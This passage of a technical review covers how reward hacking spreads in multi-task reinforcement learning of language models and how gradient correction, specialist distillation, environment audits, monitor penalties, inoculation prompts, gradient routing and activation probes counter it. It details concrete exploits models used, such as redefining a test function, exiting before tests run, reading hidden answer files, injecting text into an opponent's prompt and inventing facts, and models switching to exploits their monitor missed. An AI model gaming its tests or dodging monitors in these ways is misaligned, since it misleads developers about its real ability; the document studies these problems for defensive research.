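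The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) averages the tasks' gradients, using the weights that make the average as short as possible. To first order, a step along this average improves every task, and tasks with a positive weight improve equally. If no step can improve every task, MGDA stops. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted MGDA to deep networks and reported better results than earlier weighting methods on digit recognition, scene understanding and labelling photographs.

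Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, point out that MGDA and PCGrad can each stop at many different trade-offs between the tasks, depending on where training starts. Their method, CAGrad, instead stays close to the average gradient $g_0$ and looks for the nearby update that most helps the task gaining least:

$$\max_d\,\min_i\,\langle g_i,d\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert d-g_0\rVert\le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert.$$

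With $c=0$, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and with a very large $c$ it becomes MGDA. For any $c$ below 1, Liu and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness conditions, training converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. On a toy problem with two parameters, plain averaging got stuck from two of five starting points, while CAGrad, MGDA and PCGrad did not.

This table applies each rule to the same two gradients. The last two columns rescale every update to length 1 to make the effects comparable. For GradNorm, the table equalizes the gradient lengths and omits the adjustment for tasks that are learned slowly.

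| Rule | Combined update | Effect on honest reward | Effect on exploit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | −0.45 | +4.92 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.12, 2) | +0.06 | +3.82 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | +0.14 | +3.54 |
| GradNorm | (1.2, 2.4) | +0.45 | +2.24 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Honest gradient alone | (1, 0) | +1.00 | −3.00 |

CAGrad barely helps the honest task here, and would harm it if $c$ were below about 0.45. MGDA protects the honest task best because it gives the most influence to the shortest gradient. But once the model has mastered the exploit, the exploitable environment's gradient may be the shortest.

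MGDA also has a problem when all of an environment's groups are silent. That environment's gradient is zero, so the shortest possible average of the gradients is zero too, and the model learns nothing from any environment in that step. In the ten-environment suite, with four prompts per environment, at least one of the nine clean environments would be silent in about 94% of steps. To avoid this, the code would have to leave silent environments out of the calculation.

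### Whether these methods beat a plain sum

Two papers from 2022 argued that much of the reported benefit of specialized multi-task methods came from weak baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* found that simply adding up the losses matched or beat these methods once training used standard regularization and stabilization techniques. Xin and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found no improvement over a weighted sum with well-tuned weights.

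*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu et al., 2023) offers a theoretical reply. It proves for a class of linear models that, when the model is too small to fit all the tasks, there are balanced trade-offs that no weighted sum can achieve. A practical reply is that searching for good weights takes a lot of compute as the number of tasks grows. Wu and colleagues, who measured the large differences in gradient length between language-model tasks, call for methods that correct gradients directly.

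Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, applied PCGrad to reinforcement learning of language models. They tried it on the whole gradient at once and separately within each module, such as one layer's attention block. Projecting the whole gradient treats all modules alike, even when the gradients conflict in some and agree in others. Two later papers compared the modular version with other methods on their own benchmarks. The figures are average scores in per cent and are comparable only within a row.

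| Study and model | Domains | Plain mixing | Whole-model PCGrad | Modular PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| *Harmony in Diversity*, Qwen3-8B | 5 | 51.4 | – | 52.6 |
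| *One Step, One Lead*, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 43.0 | – | 45.6 |
| *One Step, One Lead*, Qwen3-8B-Base | 4 | 35.1 | – | 32.7 |

The modular version usually helps, but much simpler changes sometimes help as much. In *Harmony in Diversity* (Yu and colleagues), DAPO scored 52.7 without gradient surgery, and the small difference from modular PCGrad is well within the variation between runs. The last two rows come from *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On the smaller model, plain GRPO with a slight penalty for drifting from the original model scored 37.0, over four points above modular PCGrad. On the larger model, the penalty made almost no difference.

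Much of the difference between those last two rows comes from code scores. Modular PCGrad raised the larger model's code score from 33.1 to 38.6 but lowered the smaller model's from 17.5 to 8.8. Plain mixing had the opposite effect, lowering the larger model's score to 26.0 and raising the smaller model's to 21.2.

The extra computation is small. Cai and colleagues spent about 163 seconds on projections in a run of about 30 hours. Memory is a bigger problem, because the code has to hold a separate gradient for every task, plus a projected copy of each. For a model with 30 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, ten environments would need about 1.2 terabytes, or 19 gigabytes on each of 64 chips. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of environments, so a developer with thousands of them would have to group them first. Liu and colleagues suggest reducing the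 computation in CAGrad by computing separate gradients for only a random subset of tasks at each step.

### What gradient surgery would do about an exploit

These experiments all used ordinary tasks. The methods have a basic weakness when applied to exploits because they treat every environment's reward as equally legitimate. PCGrad stops the exploit from lowering the honest reward, but it also removes the part of the honest gradient that would have made the exploit less likely. In the example, the honest gradient lowers the exploit reward by 3 before the projection and has no effect on it afterward. CAGrad's guarantee concerns the average over all tasks, so reward from exploits counts as progress.

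A developer who knew which gradient to trust could project only the other one. The update would then be (1, 4), which would preserve all progress on the honest task. A small set of problems with reliable scoring, like the one GradAlign uses to select training problems, could supply the trusted gradient.

PCGrad also does nothing when gradients are perpendicular, and most measured cosines between domains are close to zero. At a cosine of −0.01, adding the two gradients harms the honest task only if the exploit gradient is more than 100 times as long as the honest one. An exploit could still slow learning on the clean tasks through gradient clipping, and PCGrad would not prevent this.

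Ding and colleagues found that a cosine near zero doesn't rule out harm, and Lin and colleagues add that damage can build up between steps. They updated a model on one domain and then on another, and measured the effect on the first. The two gradients had a positive cosine in nine of 16 trials, but in some of those nine the second update still did substantial damage. The damage correlated with how far the second update raised token probabilities that the first had just lowered, although the correlation was only 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69).

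Their remedy, OSOL, gives one domain extra weight at each step. Within that domain, it slightly penalizes tokens that the previous update made less likely, so that the new update doesn't immediately reverse the old one. It had the highest average on both models, 48.2 and 37.4. But if the previous update came mostly from an exploit and made honest mathematics solutions less likely, the penalty might slow the recovery of those solutions. OSOL also seems fragile, since choosing the size of the penalties at random left the smaller model at 18.4, below its score of 22.4 before any reinforcement learning.

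A method that uses one gradient per environment cannot detect conflicts within an environment. Suppose the honest gradient of (1, 0) and the exploit gradient of (−3, 4) come from different rollouts in the same coding environment. The code adds them before applying PCGrad, so PCGrad receives only their sum, (−2, 4). Grouping environments to save memory also hides conflicts within each group. To separate the rollouts, the developer would need to know which ones used the exploit, and could then simply withhold their reward.

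Yu and colleagues' method, MCPO, cuts each rollout into segments at points where the model was uncertain about the next token. It then estimates whether learning from one segment would help or hinder another, and adds a training term that draws on the helpful pairs and contrasts them with the harmful ones. Qwen3-8B scored 56.6 with MCPO, compared with 55.5 when separate models were trained on each domain. But MCPO counts segments as helpful if they reinforce each other, so if the same exploit works in two environments, MCPO could strengthen it.

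Even a perfect correction for conflicts would do nothing for a hard task whose groups are all silent.

### Training on one domain after another

Training on one domain at a time avoids combining gradients from different domains. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the predecessor of *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, trained a model first with human-preference rewards, then on instruction following, mathematics, code and finally software engineering. One stated reason was that responses in different domains take very different amounts of time to generate and check. The report found that later stages rarely lowered the scores reached in earlier ones.

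In other experiments, the result depended heavily on the order. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
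| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Mixing gave this model its best science and logic scores, so training separately would have lowered them. In contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that training in stages worked better than mixing for two models trained on mathematics, science, logic and code. The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, raised its average score by 7.5 points when trained in stages and by 5.6 points with mixing.

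Cai and colleagues saw more damage when they combined mathematics with open-ended chat. In Qwen2.5-7B, chat training alone gave a chat score of 47.9. The score was 41.0 if mathematics training followed and 38.3 if it came first. So a later stage can erase what the model learned earlier, and an early stage can also limit what it learns later. They link this limit to a drop in entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. Mathematics training usually lowered entropy, and chat training usually raised it.

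The same could happen after a stage with an exploit. During that stage, no other domain would compete for the update or be affected by clipping. But if the exploit made the model's attempts less varied, the next domain would start with fewer promising attempts to reinforce, which would still be starvation. Putting the exploitable stage last avoids this problem, but its updates could then erode skills the model has already learned, with no later stage to restore them.

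### Training specialists and combining them

Developers can also train copies of one model on separate domains and then combine them. The simplest way is to add up the changes in their weights. Zhu and colleagues did this with four specialists, and the merged model kept about 95% of their performance. After further training on 5% as many examples, it slightly surpassed them.

Merging can also fail badly. When Cai and colleagues averaged the weights of Qwen specialists as a baseline, the merged model scored 6.9 on chat, compared with 38.0 for plain mixing. The difference in domains may explain this, since all four of Zhu and colleagues' tasks had answers that a program could check.

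Many recent reports combine specialists through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate one or more teachers. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) used specialists to generate training data for the final model, which then went through a single mixed stage of reinforcement learning. It used one mixed stage partly to avoid the forgetting that comes with successive stages.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a version in which the student writes the rollouts itself. The specialist for that domain then rates every token. In its simplest form, the token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$ gets the advantage

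$$A_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(a_t\mid s_t),$$

so tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does become more likely. Unlike GRPO, this gives a signal on every prompt, even if all attempts would fail.

Three technical reports give different reasons for separating the domains. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), which uses four specialists, says that joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile competing updates, and that the result of sequential training depends on the order. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which uses five, describes a "see-saw effect" with weight merging and sequential fine-tuning, where improving one domain may degrade another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cites the benefit of training and evaluating its two experts independently before combining them.

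The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest set in this group, with twelve specialist teachers of 250 billion parameters each. Only one teacher rates each rollout, so the compute needed doesn't grow with the number of teachers. The twelve would not all fit on the accelerators at once, so the system keeps copies in ordinary memory and loads one at a time.

Other work addresses how to initialize the student and limit what it forgets. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges the weights of its five specialists to create the student, then uses the same specialists as teachers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also starts from a merged model, and keeps a frozen copy of that model as an additional teacher to limit forgetting. The paper credits this idea to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, where an earlier version of the student teaches the areas that no specialist covers.

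### What separation protects

While the specialists are training, an exploit in the coding environments can't slow the mathematics specialist, because the coding and mathematics specialists share no weights, batch, learning rate or clipping cap. This separation is a stronger guarantee against harm between domains than any gradient correction offers.

The guarantee doesn't cover environments within the same domain. A coding specialist may train on hundreds of environments, and if one has an exploit, it can crowd out the clean coding environments as it would in a general mixture. Training domains separately also loses any benefit that training on one domain has for another. In the Maco-RL experiments, for example, training on a mixture produced a better office assistant than training on office tasks alone.

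However, separate specialists are easier to inspect. A developer can run a trusted check on each one and retrain or leave out any that cheats. When Zhu and colleagues removed one specialist's weight changes from a merged model, the score on that specialist's task fell by 7.1 points on average, and scores on the other tasks rose slightly. A jointly trained model has no comparable part to remove.

### How a specialist can pass on an exploit

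If nobody notices that a specialist cheats, distillation teaches the student to cheat too. Suppose a coding specialist ends the program before the tests run in 90% of its attempts, and the student does so in 2%. At the token where cheating and honest attempts diverge, the exploit gets an advantage of $\ln(0.90/0.02)\approx+3.8$, and the honest continuation gets $\ln(0.10/0.98)\approx-2.3$. So even a rollout in which the student never tries the exploit pushes it away from honest work, and this stops only when the student cheats as often as the specialist.

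This can happen even if the student gets no reward from the exploitable environment. *Motif 3* (2026), which distils seven specialists into one model, turns off the environments' scoring during distillation and uses only the teachers' probabilities. Closing the loophole at that point would not help, because the student would be learning the exploit from the teacher. The developer would have to repair the environment and retrain the specialist, or use a version of the specialist from before the exploit spread.

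Distillation could also help contain the habit of cheating. If the student starts trying to cheat at mathematics, an honest mathematics specialist will usually consider those tokens unlikely and give them negative advantages. This correction applies even when no attempt succeeds, unlike the one in ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the specialist's ratings may be less reliable on text unlike anything it would write.

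When specialists write training data instead of rating tokens, the developer can search that data for exploits before training on it. The search has to be thorough, since cheating in about 1.2% of the demonstrations was enough to trigger the takeover in *Countdown-Code*. A combined model that goes through another mixed stage, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, would face the same risk if the exploit still earned reward in that stage.

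## Taking the reward away from exploits

Scaling, mixing and gradient correction all leave the exploit's reward in place, so training still favours the exploit in its own environment. A developer can remove that reward before training by repairing the scorer. For exploits that nobody found in advance, a monitor can look for suspicious rollouts during training, and the training code can treat them differently.

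### Auditing environments before training

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often the tests in coding environments accept wrong programs. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must repair a real bug in open-source software. Each task has tests and a reference fix. Rajan asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches (proposed code changes) that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it behaved differently from the reference fix on some input.

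Of 49 tasks, 11 (22.4%) accepted an exploit. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs. An audit that finds nothing therefore shows only that a particular attacker failed. One exploit, for the web framework Django, set the required security variables only for the exact file names used in the test.

Comparing patches with the reference fix prevented false alarms. Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it passed only with the correct fix. A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong, but a difference on an input described in the bug report is stronger evidence of a wrong fix. Sonnet 5.5 found patches with such a difference for 21.8% of the tasks.

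A task that an attacker can exploit won't necessarily reward exploits in training, because the attacker saw the tests and part of the reference fix and was told to cheat. Rajan therefore also examined attempts from SWE-smith, a public collection that other researchers had used to fine-tune a coding model. The collection included only attempts that had passed their tests. Of 873 attempts whose code differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different answer on a case described in the bug report, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. Reinforcement learning with the same tests could raise the share of wrong fixes.

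### Whether to repair or drop an environment

Rajan sorted 50 tasks with a score that combined how often exploits passed with three other measures, including how well the tests separated good patches from bad ones. Rajan left the 38 tasks that scored above 0.70 unchanged, sent the 11 between 0.40 and 0.70 to repair, and marked the remaining one for removal. The score is too lenient to use alone, because Sonnet 5.5 could exploit at least 28 of the 50 tasks in each run, so at least 16 of the 38 kept tasks were exploitable.

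An environment is worth repairing if it teaches something the rest of the suite doesn't and someone can write a check that rejects the exploit but still accepts honest solutions. Dropping it makes more sense if its instructions are ambiguous or other environments already cover the skill. A developer can also remove an environment immediately and repair it later, as Anthropic did with the ones it flagged in spring 2026.

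Repairs also need testing. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, but the reference fix failed 61.9% of them, so training on them would have punished correct work. Another model judged which repairs had succeeded, but only one of the seven exploitable tasks it reported as repaired actually was. Running the tests worked much better. In the SWE-smith data, the final procedure accepted a new test only if the reference fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. It produced such a test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes.

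Even a test that meets this standard might reject correct solutions that differ from the reference. Rajan cites an earlier OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. Large-scale repair also takes time. The maintainers of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found exploits in 23.

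### Environments with planted exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted flaws in 21 text games, whereas audits look for accidental ones. They gave the model access to a simulated file system. Some games had a hidden file with the answer, and others exposed source code with a bug that the model could use to win. In two-player games, the model could find the opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Because the researchers knew where each exploit was, a simple program could detect its use without a judge.

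Twelve models each played series of three games and, on average, used an exploit in 17.2% of the series. In separate experiments with five models, exploiting was generally more common in harder games, and explicitly forbidding it made it less common but didn't stop it. The researchers also report each model's win rate in games where it didn't cheat. This rate probably overstates honest skill, because if models cheat mostly when a game is hard, the remaining games are easier than average.

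The study evaluated existing models and trained none. In a mixed run, planted exploits would give exact labels, and switching them off would give the closed run for the four-run comparison. But planted exploits can't reveal unintended flaws.

### What each treatment does to the advantages

When a monitor flags a rollout, the training code can subtract a penalty from its reward or exclude the rollout from the update. A third approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction that permits or encourages the exploit during training and removes the instruction afterward. This is meant to teach the model to exploit only when told to.

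The table shows a group of eight rollouts of one coding problem. One is an honest solution, two are exploits and five are honest failures. Passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0. The monitor flags only the two exploits. The code uses GRPO's formula.

| Treatment | Honest solution | Each honest failure | Each exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Penalty of 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
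| Penalty of 2 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| Exclusion from the update | +2.24 | −0.45 | no update |
| Permissive prompt, same rollouts | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

A penalty of 1 cancels the exploits' reward and leaves the honest solution as the only success, so its advantage doubles. Repairing the scorer would give the same advantages. A penalty of 2 discourages the exploits more strongly, but the honest failures now score above average, so the update reinforces them too. If the exploits are excluded, the code calculates the mean and standard deviation from the other six rollouts.

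The permissive prompt doesn't directly change any of the advantages, but it usually makes exploits more common. If the group had six exploits, one honest solution and one honest failure, the solution would get an advantage of only +0.38.

No treatment of exploits can teach the model to solve a problem when none of its honest attempts succeed. If all six honest attempts had failed, penalizing the exploits by 1 or excluding them would leave the group with no training signal. A penalty of 2 would only teach the model to avoid the exploit.

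The treatments also differ in their effect on other environments. In the ten-environment suite, cancelling the exploit's reward would return the exploitable environment's share of the absolute advantage to its original 10%. With a permissive prompt, that share could still reach 43% or more, because the exploit would earn as much reward as before.

### Steering RL Training

The closest published test of all three treatments is *Steering RL Training* by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution. If the model defined its own function with that name, that function replaced the real tests. Passing earned 3 points, and correct formatting earned 0.5.

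Each condition had three runs of 200 steps with different random seeds. In the control runs, the model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. The researchers measured exploiting on test problems with the loophole open, and honest coding on problems without it. The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems.

Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. With the loophole open, exploits outnumbered honest solutions within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained models exploited the loophole in about 79% of attempts on the test problems. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Toward the end of some runs, plain exploits replaced these correct solutions, so the models were losing some of their ability to solve problems honestly. In the control runs, the exploit rate stayed near zero.

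With a perfect monitor, both a penalty and exclusion preserved honest learning. The penalty kept exploiting near zero, and exclusion kept it at 0.9%. Both also gave higher honest coding scores than the control runs, which the researchers did not expect and could not explain. They raise the possibility that the control models also wrote useless test functions, which a monitor would have discouraged.

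Less accurate monitors led to lower honest scores. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy during training and the final coding score was 0.83 for exclusion and 0.75 for penalties. At the same accuracy, exclusion left the coding score 2.3 points higher than a penalty did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But exploits took over more often with exclusion, with exploiting ending above 20% in four exclusion runs and one penalty run.

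The example group shows how the monitor's mistakes can do harm. Suppose the monitor flags the honest solution and misses one of the exploits. A penalty of 1 then gives the honest solution an advantage of −0.38 and the missed exploit +2.65. Exclusion instead removes the honest solution from the update and gives the missed exploit +2.24. Both treatments reinforce the missed exploit more than no treatment would, but only the penalty discourages the honest solution.

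Accuracy alone did not determine whether a monitor worked. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was about 80% accurate during training, and using it as a penalty prevented exploiting in all three runs. A simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, with random errors, let the exploit take over in one run of three. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, flagged most exploits but was only about 50% accurate overall, so it must have flagged many honest attempts too. Using this judge as a penalty still gave some protection, but with exclusion, exploits took over in two of three runs. Both treatments with this judge substantially reduced honest learning.

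Most runs ended with an exploit rate either near zero or between 40% and 60%, and runs with the same settings could end differently. Comparing only one run of each treatment could easily have made the worse treatment look better.

### How accurate a monitor has to be

Suppose a monitor misses a fraction $m$ of exploits and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest attempts. Honest attempts succeed with probability $p$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ times the reward for passing. Ignoring the formatting points, an honest attempt earns $p-\lambda f$ on average and an exploit earns $1-\lambda(1-m)$, in units of that reward. Honest work pays more if

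$$\lambda>\frac{1-p}{1-m-f}.$$

For a penalty equal to the reward, this simplifies to $p>m+f$. With the simulated 90% monitor, both error rates are 10%, so exploiting has a higher expected reward on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time. In *Steering RL Training*, the untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems on average, so many problems would have fallen below that threshold.

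At a success rate of 2%, the two error rates would have to add up to less than 2%. Raising the penalty is easier than getting the error rates that low. With both error rates at 10%, a penalty of 1.23 times the reward would be enough. The researchers similarly suggest raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 for the run that failed. They also warn that a larger penalty punishes wrongly flagged honest attempts more.

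False alarms could also slow learning in other environments. Suppose almost every attempt in one of the suite's ten environments fails honestly, and the monitor randomly flags a tenth of these failures. Any penalty for flagged attempts then creates two levels of reward, and GRPO rescales the difference. The environment would account for about 29% of the suite's absolute advantage, the same share as with a 10% success rate, but most of this signal would be noise. Excluding the flagged rollouts would avoid the problem.

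### What an exploit cost in honest learning

A follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), gives exact figures for a different task, writing a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. It used ten seeds per condition. The reward combined three scores: correctness, the fraction of factual claims that a judge could confirm from the person's Wikipedia article; detail, the number of claims divided by 15, capped at 1; and quality, a judge's rating of the writing.

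The exploitable version counted detail twice, so inventing facts increased the reward. The prompts were otherwise the same, which makes the version with equal weights a proper control.

| Score | Before training | Equal weights | Detail counted twice | Detail counted twice, with improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
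| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Correctness was 0.38 lower with the exploitable reward than with the clean one. Clean training raised it by 0.26, while training with the exploit left it 0.12 below where it started. The standard errors of the two trained scores were at most 0.02, so the difference is far larger than the variation between runs. The three scores add up to 1.46 with the exploitable reward and 1.40 with the clean one, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the drop in correctness.

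Part of the drop may come from the way the judge measured correctness. It received only about the first 2,000 tokens of each Wikipedia article and marked any claim it couldn't confirm as wrong. A biography with many specific claims is more likely to include true ones that the excerpt doesn't mention. But the number of confirmed facts per biography, estimated by multiplying the average scores, also fell, from about 2.7 with the clean reward to 1.6 with the exploitable one.

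The last column shows the result of penalizing rollouts flagged by a more capable judge with a lower threshold and replacing some of the hardest biographies with easier ones. This fully suppressed the exploit but recovered only 0.21 of the 0.38 lost in correctness. A basic judge gave no benefit, with correctness at 0.09. Stopping an exploit therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns as much as it would have with a clean reward.

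This is direct evidence that the exploit starved honest learning inside the exploitable environment. The model trained only on biographies, so the result doesn't show how much the exploit would have hurt learning on other tasks.

Wong and colleagues also repeated the LeetCode experiment with runs of 400 steps. This time, using a perfect monitor to exclude every exploit failed in four of ten runs. The monitor counted a rollout as an exploit only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the update and reinforced replacing them. Flagging every rollout that replaces the tests would be safer.

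Easier problems helped even without a monitor. Exploits took over in all ten runs when the model could initially solve about 20% of the training problems, but in six when it could solve 49%. On average, exploits also took over about 70 steps later on the easier problems, and final honest scores were about 4 points higher. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems made little difference, so the easier problems did not merely delay the exploit. These results fit Wu and Tang's finding that a shortage of honest reward brings the exploit on sooner.

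*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper from the same project, reports that models trained with its best treatments performed comparably to cleanly trained ones without exploiting significantly more. In the later study, however, no treatment fully prevented exploits without reducing performance somewhat.

### Permitting the exploit during training

*Steering RL Training* used several inoculation prompts, including one that told the model its sole objective was to pass the tests and another that also described the loophole. After the researchers removed the prompt, the model exploited the loophole at a low rate in some runs and almost every time in others. The prompt that protected best against exploiting also reduced honest coding the most.

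Khalifa and colleagues found that penalties and inoculation prompts both brought cheating on the *Countdown-Code* puzzles below 20%. The prompts worked faster, but the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered. Penalties preserved more of the honest performance, and larger penalties reduced cheating more.

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop the exploit from appearing after training, not to help the model learn the task. It requires no monitor during training, but exploits still earn reward while the prompt is in place, and they use up rollouts that could have been honest practice.

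### Confining the exploit to removable parameters

The main objection to penalizing detected exploits is that it can teach a model to hide them rather than stop using them. One alternative is to repair the scorer, which leaves no monitor for the model to evade, and another is to use a better monitor. In the 2026 LeetCode experiments, the final coding score was 19.4% with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with the weaker Qwen3 235B, although the two judges were about equally accurate before training.

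A third reply is to keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, from October 2026, does this with a method called GRAFT. It adds two small sets of new parameters, called adapters, to a frozen model. The "retain" adapter is meant to learn the task and the "forget" adapter to learn the exploit. Training then works as follows:

1. The model writes its rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the environment scores them as usual.
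2. If the monitor doesn't flag a rollout, the rollout updates both adapters.
3. If the monitor flags a rollout, it updates only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. The retain adapter also trains by itself in a similar environment that has no exploits.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

GRAFT leaves flagged rollouts out of the group's mean but includes them in its standard deviation. In the group of eight, the honest solution would get +1.72 and each honest failure −0.34. The two exploits would also get +1.72 each, but this would affect only the forget adapter.

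The researchers tested GRAFT on *Countdown-Code* with Qwen3-8B, after fine-tuning the model on data that included a few exploits. The monitor could detect only one kind of exploit, replacing the test with one that always passes. With no treatment, the model cheated on most problems. Two of three runs collapsed, and the average score on a clean version of the task fell far below that of the starting model. With a penalty, the model stopped using the detectable exploit, but on about 26% of problems it removed a rule from the test instead, which the monitor missed.

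With GRAFT, the model used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted the forget adapter. Afterward, its rate of every kind of exploit was close to zero, and its solve rate on clean problems was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Without the routing step, the model solved as many problems but still cheated about 22% of the time.

In another version of the experiment, only half of the prompts had an exploit. GRAFT did about as well as inoculation prompting and better than the other treatments. This setup is closer to a mixed suite, but the clean and exploitable prompts all used the same kind of puzzle.

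In a mixed run, GRAFT should keep most of the exploit's gradient away from the parameters that the clean tasks depend on. But the exploits still take up rollouts. If 38% of attempts in an environment are exploits, the retain adapter learns directly from only the other 62%. GRAFT also requires a clean environment similar to the exploitable one, which a developer may not have. And although undetected exploits didn't spread in this experiment, an exploit that the monitor never flags could update the retain adapter.

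### Using the model's internal activations

Wu and Tang use the model's activations to reduce the reward for exploits. Their method, Advantage Modification, starts with pairs of sentences about everyday situations that differ only in whether someone takes an illegitimate shortcut. They average the difference between the activations for the two sentences over 60 such pairs to get a "shortcut" direction $d$. If $h_i$ stands for the activations for rollout $i$, its shortcut score is $s_i=h_i\cdot d$. The code compares this score with the average for the group and subtracts a penalty if it is higher:

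$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\,0.1)},\qquad r_i'=r_i-\alpha\max(z_i,0).$$

Here $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\alpha$, which sets the size of the penalty, is 2 in the main experiments. GRPO then computes the advantages from the modified rewards. The paper says the activations come from the last token of the prompt, but every rollout in a group has the same prompt, so the method can work only if the scores reflect each rollout's own text.

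In the experiments where two small models could rewrite their tests, the score separated exploits from other rollouts well. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it reached 97, compared with 51 to 57 for unrelated directions such as formality. The shortcut direction also barely changed during training. Unlike an ordinary probe, the score needs no labelled examples of the exploit, so it might catch new ones. Wu and Tang report that Advantage Modification suppressed exploiting more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the model's activations as it wrote.

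However, the penalty gets weaker as the exploit spreads, because it depends on how much a rollout differs from the rest of its group. In these experiments, passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned another 0.5. If four of 16 rollouts exploit and have the same high score, while the other 12 have the same low score, each exploit loses about 3.5 points and ends up with almost none, which is less than the 0.5 earned by an honest failure that compiles. If eight exploit, each loses only 2 points and keeps 1.5. If all 16 do, the penalty disappears. The method therefore has to act before the exploit becomes common.

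Wu and Tang also tested a version that multiplies the reward instead:

$$r_i'=r_i\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z_i}}\right)\quad\text{if } z_i>0.$$

With $\alpha=2$, the factor in parentheses is never positive, so every rollout with an above-average shortcut score gets zero or negative reward. This works even when half the group exploits. But some rollouts will have above-average scores even in a group with no exploits, and any honest solutions among them would lose their reward too. In a clean environment where successes are rare, this could remove much of the signal the model needs to learn.
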